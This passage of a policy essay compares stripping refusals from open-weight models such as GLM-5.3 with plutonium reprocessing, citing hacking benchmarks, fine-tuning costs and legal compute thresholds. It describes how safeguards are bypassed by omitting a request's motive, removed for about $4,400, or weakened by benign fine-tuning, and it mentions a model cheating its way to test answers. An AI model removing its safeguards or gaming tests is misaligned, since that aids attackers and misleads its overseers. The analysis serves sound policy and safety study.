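Z.ai is a large company, and few of the people who download its models could repeat what it did. But the result casts doubt on the assumption that a single later step releases the danger. Removing refusals from GLM-5.2 would have given an attacker only the capabilities GLM-5.2 already had. A well-funded group could in principle have trained the same published weights into a much more capable model, and a government that watched only for the removal of refusals would have missed it.

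### Government tests of the 2026 models

Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), have done much of the public testing of these models. Most of their published work on open-weight models concerns hacking. This is partly because hacking is easier to test safely than biology, as a model can attack a simulated company without harming anyone.

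One of the main tests in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is ExploitBench. The model receives a version of V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages, along with the patch for a known flaw in it, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws and gives partial credit through 16 markers, which range from reaching the faulty code and causing a crash to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can make the target run any code. CAISI reports the percentage of available markers the model reached.

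AISI also runs The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used both tests in a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

Companies have given GLM-5.3 more attention. A news report by Baptista and Chen gives Z.ai's own ExploitBench results. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests in which the security firm Irregular used 13 attack scenarios based partly on real incidents. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) counted successful attempts to build an exploit, a piece of code that turns a flaw into an attack.

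| Who tested | Measure | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | ExploitBench, partial credit | GLM-5.2: 21.4% | Claude Mythos Preview: 57.2% |
| UK AISI / CAISI | ExploitBench, partial credit | Kimi K3: 32%; GLM-5.2: 24% | |
| UK AISI / CAISI | ExploitBench, arbitrary code execution | Kimi K3: 0 of 41 | Most capable models: 20 of 41 on average |
| UK AISI / CAISI | The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | Kimi K3: 17; GLM-5.2: 11 | Most capable US models: 28.5 |
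| Z.ai, in Baptista and Chen | ExploitBench | GLM-5.3: 54.4% | Claude Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Irregular, in Pogorelec | Scenarios completed at least once | GLM-5.3: 3 of 13 | |
| Fasano and colleagues | Successful exploit attempts | GLM-5.3: 50 of 410 | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 |

These results look inconsistent mainly because the testers counted different things. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench without completing a full attack, because a model can reach many of the early markers and still fail to take over the target. So a percentage that includes partial credit can't be compared directly with a count of finished exploits.

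The success rate also depends on how repeated attempts are counted. Suppose a model succeeds once in ten tries at each of ten tasks. It has succeeded in 10 percent of its attempts, but it has completed 100 percent of the tasks at least once, which is the measure Irregular used. Both figures are correct, and which one is more relevant depends on whether an attacker can keep trying. An attacker working on a private copy of some software can fail nine times and try again, but one inside a guarded network probably can't.

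Even the same test gives different numbers when different groups run it. GLM-5.2 is at 21.4 percent in CAISI's July report and 24 percent in its joint assessment with the UK, so a gap of two or three points between models means very little. Anthropic's counts of 50 and 56 are also too close to show a real difference between the two models. With 410 independent attempts each, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about ten.

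Still, some of the results agree. Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.3 (54.4 percent) is close to CAISI's for Claude Mythos Preview (57.2 percent), and Anthropic also found the two models nearly tied, using a different method. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help, and gave access only to selected defenders. If these comparisons are roughly right, a model of similar skill was free to download less than five months later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

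GLM-5.3 was behind the best closed models of its time. In a timed test by Z.ai, it completed 130 attack-development tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 247. GLM-5.3 achieved the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model but, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), it still trailed the leaders.

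Some of the skill may also be memorization. When Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in public software, code the model had memorized in training contributed to roughly 80 percent of the successful runs examined. An attacker may not care where an answer comes from, but a model that depends on memorized code should do worse on private software it wasn't trained on.

### Models that don't refuse in the first place

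None of these government tests measured a safety gap. CAISI left the models' refusal training in place and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound, since anyone with the weights can remove the refusals. But the refusals were much less of an obstacle than one might expect.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it. But it refused none of CAISI's ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building a working attack but state no malicious purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks either, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's scenarios.

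Where GLM-5.3 did have safeguards, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around them between 64 and 100 percent of the time. None of these techniques worked on the protected Claude models they tested. Anthropic sells a competing product and has an obvious interest in this result, but the government tests of the two earlier models support the same conclusion.

For hacking, the spent-fuel comparison overstates how much the safeguards protect, because an attacker who leaves out the motive doesn't need to remove them. Refusal training of this kind teaches a model to refuse mostly based on how a request sounds, and a request to turn a flaw into a working attack sounds much the same whether it comes from a criminal or from a company checking its own software.

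A small safety gap is reassuring only if the model's dangerous capability without safeguards is also low. The gap is zero for a model that has no dangerous knowledge, but it is also zero for one that complies with every request both before and after its safeguards are removed.

In biology, by contrast, the original Llama models and gpt-oss refused nearly all the openly dangerous questions, and removing the refusals made a large difference. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. A control on safeguard removal could therefore do more in biology, where the danger is usually clear from the request itself.

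### Is reactor-grade plutonium good enough for a bomb?

The argument also assumes that the freed product is worth worrying about. Nuclear specialists have argued for decades about whether that is true of plutonium from power reactors. Weapons-grade plutonium is normally about 93 percent plutonium-239. The plutonium in the French spent fuel described earlier is less than 60 percent plutonium-239, and much of the rest is plutonium-240.

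Plutonium-240 gives off neutrons spontaneously. They can start the chain reaction too early, so the bomb blows itself apart before much of the plutonium has split. Reactor-grade plutonium also produces more heat and radiation, which makes it unpleasant to work with and store. Some people in the nuclear industry conclude that it is practically useless for weapons. They can point out that no country is known to have built its arsenal from it, and that several paid for special reactors to make better plutonium.

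American weapons scientists have mostly disagreed in public. J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, argued that even a bomb that went off too early could have a yield of around a kiloton, perhaps a fifteenth of the Hiroshima bomb's but still devastating in a city. The US Department of Energy reached a similar conclusion in 1997 and added that an advanced nuclear state could build a considerably better bomb.

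The United States also exploded a device in 1962 that used what it called reactor-grade plutonium, supplied by Britain, and made this public in 1977. The test is weaker evidence than people often assume that plutonium from modern power stations can be used in a bomb. At the time, American officials used "reactor-grade" for any plutonium with more than about 7 percent plutonium-240, and they have never published the exact composition of the plutonium in the test. Fuel spent less time in British reactors of that era than it does in a modern power station, so the plutonium was probably closer to weapons-grade.

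Reactor-grade plutonium seems to be a poor choice of weapons material for a country that has alternatives, but a real danger in the hands of one that doesn't. The IAEA in effect takes this view, since it applies its 8 kg threshold to almost all plutonium, whatever the grade.

Open-weight models call for the same caution, even though they are usually some months behind the best closed models and fine-tuning away their refusals can make them slightly less capable. Kimi K3 completed no full exploits in ExploitBench, but it completed all 32 steps of AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the result applies to small, badly protected organisations, of which there are a great many.

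### The missing attacks

In October 2026 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a severe attack to GLM-5.3. The warnings before its release were forceful, and anyone who expected disaster within weeks was wrong.

Technical skill may not be what holds most attackers back. Criminals already have plenty of tools, and they still have to turn stolen data into money. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe agrees that no single task limits most of the criminal economy, but expects privately run AI agents to transform it because they can help with many tasks at once. If Saxe is right, the harm would probably appear as a gradual increase in ordinary break-ins, and there might never be one spectacular attack to attribute to AI.

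Defenders may also have used the time well. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. The organisations Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to had a longer head start and found more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

But Lambert was writing at most about two months after the weights came out, and investigators can take longer than that to work out who carried out an attack, let alone which model the attackers used. Open-weight models also leave investigators less evidence. Anthropic could document an espionage campaign that relied on Claude because the attackers were using its own service. If they had downloaded a model instead, there would have been no provider to notice them. Public knowledge of AI misuse therefore comes disproportionately from hosted models, and one would expect few known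 cases involving open-weight models whether or not the attacks were happening.

Axios mentioned in August, before the GLM-5.3 weights were public, that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. This is only loosely relevant, since an "agent" can be open-source software that runs on any company's model.

Waiting longer will help somewhat. People have had gpt-oss since August 2025, so the lack of a known catastrophe involving it is stronger evidence, but about a much weaker model. By the time GLM-5.3 has been out that long, newer models will matter more. India's reprocessing plant opened in 1964, and the first explosion using its plutonium came ten years later. A hacker would need less time than that, but two months without a known catastrophe is still weak evidence that a model is safe.

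## How hard each step is and who can see it

India's government took about three years to build the plant that separated plutonium from the CIRUS fuel. Anthropic removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals with about $4,400 worth of computing. Reprocessing takes so much more money, skill and time than fine-tuning that the exact figures hardly matter. The two differ less in visibility, because nuclear inspectors have trouble tracking plutonium through a working reprocessing plant, although they at least know where the plant is.

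### Why a reprocessing plant costs so much

Chemists worked out how to separate plutonium in the 1940s, and the main difficulty now is radiation. Many of the fission products in spent fuel give off gamma rays as they decay, and these pass easily through clothing and thin metal. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the dose rate at the surface of a typical spent fuel assembly is still above 10,000 rem an hour ten years after it leaves the reactor. About 500 rem received all at once is fatal, so a person standing against the assembly would get a fatal dose in about three minutes. Waiting longer doesn't help much, because by then most of the gamma radiation comes from caesium-137, which takes 30 years to lose half its strength.

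Spent fuel is so radioactive that workers handle it by remote control, from behind concrete walls that may be more than a metre thick. At a power station the fuel stays inside sealed metal tubes, but a reprocessing plant has to open the tubes and dissolve the fuel. That spreads radioactive material through tanks and pipes and makes parts of the plant too dangerous to enter, so even a simple repair can be a major project. In 2005, staff at THORP, a British commercial plant, discovered that a broken pipe had leaked about 83,000 litres of dissolved fuel onto the floor of a sealed chamber. Nobody was hurt, but the plant stayed shut for roughly two years.

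Japan has been building a commercial reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in the north of its main island, since 1993. The plant was originally due to be finished in 1997, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024) reports the 27th postponement, to the financial year ending in March 2027. That date will probably slip too. In Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), the governor of the surrounding prefecture says that completion "will definitely be delayed" again, while the national government insists that the deadline stands. nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) reports that the plant was still unfinished in September and that Japan had yet to choose a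 burial site for the waste it will produce.

The first estimate of the Rokkasho plant's construction cost was 760 billion yen, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Rokkasho costs rise again* (2025) gives 3.7 trillion yen (about $25 billion), nearly five times as much and more than most large power reactors cost. Running the plant for 40 years and then dismantling it brings the total to 15.6 trillion yen ($104 billion). The Japan Times reported in 2018 that dismantling Japan's first reprocessing plant, which opened at Tokai in 1977, would take 70 years and cost about 1 trillion yen.

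Much of the recent delay at Rokkasho came from safety concerns. The operator has spent years trying to convince the regulator that the buildings can survive an earthquake. In 2017 it also emerged that staff had not inspected one area for 14 years, and that nearly a tonne of rainwater had poured into a building housing an emergency generator. The $25 billion is therefore the price of reprocessing hundreds of tonnes of fuel a year in an earthquake zone, under a strict regulator, without harming people nearby.

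A government that wanted only a few bombs and worried less about its neighbours could use a much smaller plant than Japan's Rokkasho. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the operator expects to get its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium from 70 tonnes of fuel, enough for 75 explosives at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg each. India became a nuclear power using its plant at Trombay, which could handle only 30 tonnes of fuel a year.

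### The quick and secret plant

In the late 1970s, there was political debate about how small such a plant could be and how quickly a country could build one. On 30 August 1977, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre in Tennessee, produced a memorandum with a conceptual design for a simple reprocessing plant. The laboratory estimated that a country could build the plant and start it up in four to six months. This was alarming because many countries without nuclear weapons had power stations with pools full of spent fuel. If the estimate was right, such a country could keep all its fuel under inspection until the plant was nearly ready, then separate plutonium before other governments agreed on a response.

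The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the claim in *Quick and Secret Construction of Plutonium Reprocessing Plants* (1978). It concluded that many of these countries had the technical ability to build and run a plant, or could acquire it, if they weren't in a hurry. GAO found that experts disagreed widely about how quickly it could be done, and judged four to six months "not highly probable" but credible in some circumstances.

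GAO could say least about whether such a plant could be kept secret, because it had only limited access to the relevant information. The government agencies involved thought that a country building one would run a substantial risk of detection. GAO accepted that this was their view but noted that detection efforts were limited in scope.

GAO thought the memorandum should have little influence on whether to allow reprocessing. American policy aimed mainly at limiting the spread of legitimate plants. That focus makes sense given what India had done four years earlier. A country that openly owns a plant already has trained staff and perhaps a stock of plutonium, so it has no need to rush to build a secret one.

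Later cases support both sides of the argument about secrecy. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982 without telling the IAEA. Inspectors had missed it for 22 years, but the amount was less than a gram, and a bomb needs thousands of times more. North Korea was less successful at hiding a larger effort. In 1992 it declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but the IAEA's analysis of samples from the site indicated that it had done so several times. Reprocessing leaves chemical evidence that can last for years. It also releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is difficult to trap, and American intelligence measured it in the air to estimate Soviet plutonium production.

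The Oak Ridge estimate is the most pessimistic of the well-known ones, but it still assumes that the builder is a state. The work requires a site, a team of engineers and chemists, several months, and above all a supply of spent fuel, which hardly anyone without a reactor can get. These requirements limit the concern to perhaps a few dozen governments.

### What it costs to remove the refusals

In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals from the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200.

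GLM-5.3 has more than ten times as many parameters and is far more capable. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the costs that Anthropic reported when Fasano and colleagues tested it. Anthropic used about 2,200 GPU-hours (hours of use of a single graphics processor, the chip that does most AI training), which cost roughly $4,400 at about $2 an hour. The model refused more than 90 percent of clearly harmful requests before fine-tuning and between 2 and 12 percent afterwards. Its performance on science questions did not fall. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need closer to 600 GPU-hours, or about $1,200.

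The work is also quick. On 64 rented chips running at once, 2,200 GPU-hours would take about a day and a half, and 600 would take under ten hours.

The $4,400 covers only computing, not the work of Anthropic's AI researchers, who are among the most skilled in the world, and the $1,200 is only an estimate of what somebody else would spend. Vonk, a Dutch blogger who usually argues for running models on one's own machine, points out Anthropic's commercial interest but accepts the figures. They are also consistent with Vonk's report that altered versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release, although those versions may not work as well as Anthropic's.

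If salaries and failed attempts raised Anthropic's figure tenfold, to $44,000, the job would still be affordable for a small criminal group and cheap for any government. The reprocessing estimates would have to be many thousands of times too high for the two steps to cost about the same.

It may be more telling to compare the cost of each step with the cost of the original reactor or model. Rokkasho has cost more to build than a typical reactor, so a country that wants to reprocess its fuel commercially has to make a second investment as large as the first. A leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Removing the refusals costs $4,400, which is less than one twenty-thousandth of even $100 million.

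Skill is harder to quantify. American law restricts the sharing of knowledge about reprocessing. According to a later GAO report, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 covers even unclassified information if it isn't public and is important to the design of a reprocessing plant. An American supplier can share it only with a country that accepts US approval rights. AI researchers, by contrast, have openly published their work on removing refusals, partly because developers need to know how well their safeguards resist it. Most people who want a model without refusals don't need the skill, since they can download one that somebody else has altered.

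### Why one altered copy is enough

After separating 8 kg of plutonium, a reprocessing plant's operators have to find and process about another tonne of spent fuel to get the next 8 kg, whereas someone who has altered a model can duplicate it in the time it takes to copy a file.

One way to see the difference is to write the total cost of supplying *n* users as

total cost = F + c × n

where F is what it costs to get started and c is the additional cost of each user. For plutonium both terms are large. If Rokkasho ran for 40 years at the 400 tonnes a year its operator hopes to reach in 2030, it would separate 128 tonnes of plutonium, or 16,000 lots of 8 kg. Dividing the project's whole cost of $104 billion by that gives about $6.5 million for each lot. (This is an average that includes the cost of the buildings, so c is lower, but it isn't small.)

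Removing a model's safeguards costs about $4,400 once, and each additional user adds close to nothing. The cost per person is about $4.40 if a thousand people use the same altered copy, and about four cents if a hundred thousand do.

Difficulty therefore gives less protection against the removal of safeguards than against reprocessing. If only ten governments could build a reprocessing plant, no one else would have plutonium unless one of them sold some. If only ten people could remove a model's refusals, the public would depend on even the least responsible of them not posting the modified model. Once it was posted, everyone would have it, whether or not they had the skill to make it.

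Stopping most attempts helps much less with models than with plutonium, because anyone can download a model once it is published. If a thousand people try to divert equal amounts of plutonium and inspectors stop 99 percent of them, ten diversions succeed instead of a thousand, which is an enormous improvement. If a thousand people try to alter and publish the same model, and an authority stops each of them with 99 percent reliability, ten versions still get out on average, and one is enough for everybody who wants to download it. The chance of stopping all thousand is about 0.004 percent if the attempts are independent. A control on safeguard removal would therefore have to be almost perfect, or help in some other way, such as by delaying the first release long enough for defenders to prepare.

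The copying argument has limits. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, and its weights, stored in 141 files, are much too large to run on a laptop. Anyone who wants to use an altered copy must own or rent data-centre hardware and pay again for each use. The computing needed to run a model is more like plutonium than the weights are, because one person's use of a chip leaves less of it for others.

The cost of running a model hasn't been much of an obstacle so far. Vonk reports that one successful attack in Anthropic's tests, by the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's own prices. Models of a given ability have also been getting cheaper to run. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put the cost of running GLM-5.2 at roughly half that of the American models it rivalled in June. Still, running thousands of copies around the clock would be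 expensive, and the attacker's computing supplier might notice.

Like model weights, the drawings for a reprocessing plant can be copied, and once they leak nobody can take them back. This is partly why the Oak Ridge memorandum caused concern. But someone with a perfect set of drawings still has to build the plant and obtain the fuel, whereas someone with the altered weights already has the finished product.

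### A job far below the legal thresholds

Lawmakers have tried to make AI development visible by measuring the computing that goes into it. The usual unit is an operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, can in theory do about 10¹⁵ of them a second, and real jobs often achieve somewhat less than half of that. Assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ a second, the computing behind Anthropic's version of GLM-5.3 comes to

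2,200 hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ operations ≈ 3 × 10²¹ operations.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, and places extra duties on the model's provider. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's job used about 1/3,000 of the European threshold and 1/30,000 of the Californian one. Even if the assumed chip speed were wrong by a factor of five, the job would still fall far below both.

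Both thresholds are for whole models, but the EU also has guidance for people who modify somebody else's model. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company that changes a model may become its legal provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indication, the European Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into the original.

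Often only the original company knows that figure. In that case, the Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses a systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. The table compares all these thresholds with the two estimates for GLM-5.3.

| Legal line | Operations | Compared with 2,200 GPU-hours | Compared with 600 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, modifying an ordinary general-purpose model | 3.3 × 10²² | about 10 times larger | about 40 times larger |
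| EU, modifying a model with systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 1,000 times larger | about 4,000 times larger |
| EU, presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | about 3,000 times larger | about 12,000 times larger |
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ | about 30,000 times larger | about 120,000 times larger |

Oddly, the more dangerous the original model, the further safeguard removal falls below the one-third threshold for modifying it. The Commission's general test and this threshold also seem to conflict. A lawyer could reasonably argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, even though it takes trivial computing. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could accept that argument. It would still have to find out who made the change, and an anonymous uploader is unlikely to file the required documents.

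California's law counts later fine-tuning towards a developer's total training compute. This rule prevents a company from avoiding the threshold by dividing one large training run into several smaller ones, but it doesn't help anyone notice a small fine-tuning job by a stranger who has downloaded the weights.

Lawmakers wrote these laws to identify the companies that build powerful models, not to catch safeguard removal, and large training runs are a reasonable sign of such companies. Lowering the thresholds enough to catch safeguard removal would also cover a huge amount of ordinary work. Companies and universities constantly run jobs of 2,200 GPU-hours, which a cluster of 10,000 chips can complete in about 13 minutes.

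The job also leaves hardly any physical trace. If each chip draws about a kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, 2,200 GPU-hours take 2,200 kilowatt-hours of electricity. An average American home uses that much in about two and a half months, and it is too little for a satellite to detect. The company renting out the chips would know that a customer had used them for a day or two, but without looking at the work it couldn't tell whether the customer was removing GLM-5.3's safeguards or building a chatbot for dentists.

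### Counting fuel and counting files

Spent fuel is unusually easy to count while its assemblies are intact. Each assembly is several metres long, weighs hundreds of kilograms and has its own serial number, and moving one takes a crane and a heavily shielded container. Inspectors can find out whether any are missing by comparing the assemblies in the pool with the operator's records, and they can use cameras and seals to monitor the fuel between visits.

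Counting assemblies stops working at the reprocessing plant, because the fuel is dissolved there and inspectors have to measure how much plutonium is in the tanks, pipes and waste. Every measurement has some error. Rokkasho's operator plans to separate 3.2 tonnes of plutonium a year, so an uncertainty of 1 percent would be 32 kg, enough for four nuclear explosives by the IAEA's reckoning. At THORP, leaked liquid containing about 160 kg of plutonium probably went unnoticed on the chamber floor for around eight months.

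GAO returned to the subject after its review of the Oak Ridge memorandum. It found that American safeguards could not assure the detection of diverted material at reprocessing plants, and that better technology was needed. It also blamed the US government's opposition to reprocessing for holding back research that might have helped, while other countries kept expanding their programmes.

Nuclear accounting is weakest at reprocessing, the step that matters most. Inspectors compensate with cameras, seals, samples and their own presence in the plant. The THORP plutonium never left the building. Inspectors also know how much fuel went in and roughly how much plutonium should come out, so a persistent shortfall gives them a reason to ask questions.

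Copying a model file leaves the original in place, so no record shows anything missing. There is also no known total of copies to check against. noze's *GLM-5.3* gives 94,403 downloads of the model by 2 September 2026, within about a week of the weights becoming public, and 441,348 of the Flash version. Those figures don't show how many people have the model, because one person may download it several times, automated systems account for some of the traffic, and a single download can supply a whole company. They also leave out copies made from other copies. The licence expressly permits people to fine-tune the model and pass on the result, so they have no reason to ask Z.ai first.

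A company that hosts a model can still watch for misuse. Newsroom America (2026) reports that Anthropic automatically screens requests to its models for signs of hacking or work on biological weapons. Z.ai can do the same for customers who use GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's computers, but it can't screen requests to downloaded copies.

Outsiders can count the altered models that people publish, download them and test how often they refuse requests, which they could not do with a secret stock of plutonium. But once an altered model is public, other people can use it without having to remove the safeguards themselves. A criminal group or an intelligence service that alters a model for its own use has no reason to publish it, and outsiders would probably learn of it only from an attack, if at all.

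## Who needs the step for legitimate purposes

About 30 countries run nuclear power stations, and most of them have never built a commercial reprocessing plant. They store their spent fuel and get the same electricity, so a ban on reprocessing would affect them very little. A ban on fine-tuning would stop nearly everyone who adapts an open-weight model, including the people whose needs justify sharing such models. A ban on only the removal of safeguards would affect far fewer people, though some of them have good reasons to remove safeguards and others do it unintentionally.

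### Why some countries reprocess

Supporters of reprocessing point to the energy left in spent fuel, which Joule Post's *Can Nuclear Waste Be Recycled* (2026) puts at about 90 percent of the original potential. The French plant at La Hague, in Normandy, handles over 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and fuel makers mix the recovered plutonium with uranium to make mixed-oxide fuel, or MOX. MOX generates 10 percent of French nuclear electricity, and recycling cuts the country's use of natural uranium by up to a quarter.

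The 90 percent figure overstates the benefit of recycling, because most of that energy is in uranium-238, which ordinary reactors can hardly use. They can readily reuse the plutonium. A thousand tonnes of spent fuel contains about 10 tonnes of it, and MOX is roughly 8 percent plutonium, so France gets about one tonne of MOX for every eight tonnes of spent fuel it reprocesses. Using the rest of the energy would take fast breeder reactors like those India planned. France, Japan and the United States all spent heavily on breeders and then abandoned their large projects.

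Reprocessing also helps with waste. Plutonium-239 takes 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, and after the first few centuries plutonium accounts for most of the hazard in spent fuel. Removing it leaves a smaller volume of waste that stays dangerous for less time. In practice the benefit is smaller, because used MOX fuel, which France mostly stores, also contains plutonium. A country that reprocesses still needs to bury the remaining waste deep underground.

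The main argument against reprocessing is cost. If Japan's Rokkasho plant ran at its full design capacity of 800 tonnes a year for 40 years, its lifetime cost of $104 billion would come to $3,250 for each kilogram of spent fuel. It takes about eight kilograms of spent fuel to supply the plutonium for one kilogram of MOX fuel, so the plutonium alone would cost $26,000, while a kilogram of ordinary uranium fuel costs a few thousand dollars. This calculation is harsh because it gives no credit for easier waste disposal, and Rokkasho is unusually expensive. But in 2003 Matthew Bunn and colleagues at Harvard calculated that even at $1,000 a kilogram, reprocessing would pay for itself only if natural uranium cost about $360 a kilogram. Uranium came close to that price for a few months in 2007 but has mostly been much cheaper.

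Countries that reprocess spent fuel have also tended to separate plutonium faster than their reactors can use it. Britain closed its last reprocessing plant in 2022 with about 140 tonnes of civilian plutonium in store, enough for 17,500 nuclear explosives at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg each. Britain had spent decades recovering this plutonium as fuel, but in 2025 the government decided to turn it into a stable solid and bury it.

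France, Russia and India still reprocess civilian fuel on a substantial scale. China has a pilot plant and is building larger ones, and Japan is waiting for its Rokkasho plant to open. According to Joule Post, about 30 percent of the spent fuel discharged since the 1950s has been reprocessed, but that includes fuel from countries that have since stopped, such as Britain and Germany.

### How American policy changed

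The United States had one commercial reprocessing plant, at West Valley in New York, which ran from 1966 to 1972. India's nuclear test in 1974 made reprocessing a political problem. In October 1976 President Gerald Ford announced that reprocessing should not go ahead unless the world could control the risk of proliferation. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter deferred it indefinitely, and a nearly finished plant at Barnwell in South Carolina never opened.

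Carter hoped other countries would follow the American example, but France, Britain and Japan did not. The American ban is still a fairly good test of what honest users lose without reprocessing. American reactors kept running, and after Ronald Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, no company built a commercial plant. This suggests that honest users had lost little, though it doesn't prove that reprocessing was worthless to them, because investors may have feared that a later president would reverse the policy again.

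The United States stores about 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel, and its government has changed its policy on reprocessing. In May 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order (Federal Register, 2025) that makes it national policy to get more out of nuclear fuel "through recycling, reprocessing, and reinvigorating the commercial sector". The order requires a study of sending spent fuel from reactors to a reprocessing plant that the government would own and a private company would run. It also requires officials to respect the country's non-proliferation obligations.

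The same order halted most of a programme that diluted surplus weapons plutonium and buried it in New Mexico. The US Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Seeks to Transform Surplus Plutonium into Nuclear Fuel* (2026) describes negotiations with five companies that might turn nearly 20 tonnes of the plutonium, enough for about 2,500 nuclear explosives, into reactor fuel. *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (Kovac, 2026) reports that experts consider the plan risky and that the United States has none of the mixed-oxide reactors that could burn such plutonium.

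The department began looking in January for states willing to host fuel-cycle sites (Gardner, *US seeks interest from states in nuclear waste and reprocessing sites*, 2026). By July it had a list of five: Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho. In November it chose eight research projects to share up to $50 million (World Nuclear News, *Next-generation fuel projects get US federal funding*, 2026). Rokkasho has cost about 500 times that to build. A 2025 commentary on Energy Central predicted that the order would most likely end in "a lengthy failure", and so far the funding looks more like support for research than for an industry. Even a plant the size of La Hague could handle only 1,700 of the 2,000 tonnes that American reactors discharge each year.

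The policy change weakens the American position in talks with countries that want to reprocess spent fuel, because the United States spent decades telling them they didn't need to.

### What fine-tuning is for

People use "fine-tuning" for ordinary adaptation to a language or trade, for adaptation that happens to weaken a model's refusals, and for training meant to remove them. A rule that treats all three alike will be either very harsh on ordinary adaptation or useless against deliberate removal.

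One of the main reasons people want a model's weights is to adapt it for ordinary uses. In medicine, for example, developers have turned general models from Meta, Alibaba and Google into specialist ones such as Meditron3, Aloe and MedGemma. Some users could manage without fine-tuning by giving the model detailed instructions or letting it search a library of documents. That works for a hospital that wants answers from its own handbook, but much less well for a language the model barely knows.

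Many people need fine-tuning for legitimate purposes, while few countries need reprocessing. Forbidding all fine-tuning would therefore be more like forbidding countries to choose where their electricity goes. Forbidding only safeguard removal is more promising because very few people need it, but an authority would have to be able to distinguish it from other fine-tuning.

### Losing refusals by accident

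In 2023 the AI researcher Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on harmless examples could weaken a model's refusals. Others have since replicated this many times. In one of the most recent replications, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), Guo, Chen and colleagues trained two small open-weight models on 100 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. The examples contained nothing harmful and no refusals. The researchers then gave the models a standard set of harmful requests and had another AI model judge whether each answer was unsafe.

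They also tried a lighter and very common form of fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. The table shows the share of harmful requests that produced an unsafe answer.

| | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, lighter method | 5,000 examples, lighter method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
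| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

The alarming results came from training all the weights with aggressive settings. That training also cut Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 69 to 55 percent, which a careful user would probably notice. With the lighter method and 100 examples, both models refused slightly more than before. But real projects often use thousands of examples, and with 5,000, Llama gave unsafe answers to nearly half the harmful requests while losing only about three points on the knowledge test. A user who checked only the model's general ability would miss the problem.

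More refusal training beforehand did not reliably protect the model. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on 256 additional safety examples, which reduced its unsafe answers to zero, but training on the same 100 harmless examples then raised them to 85.7 percent.

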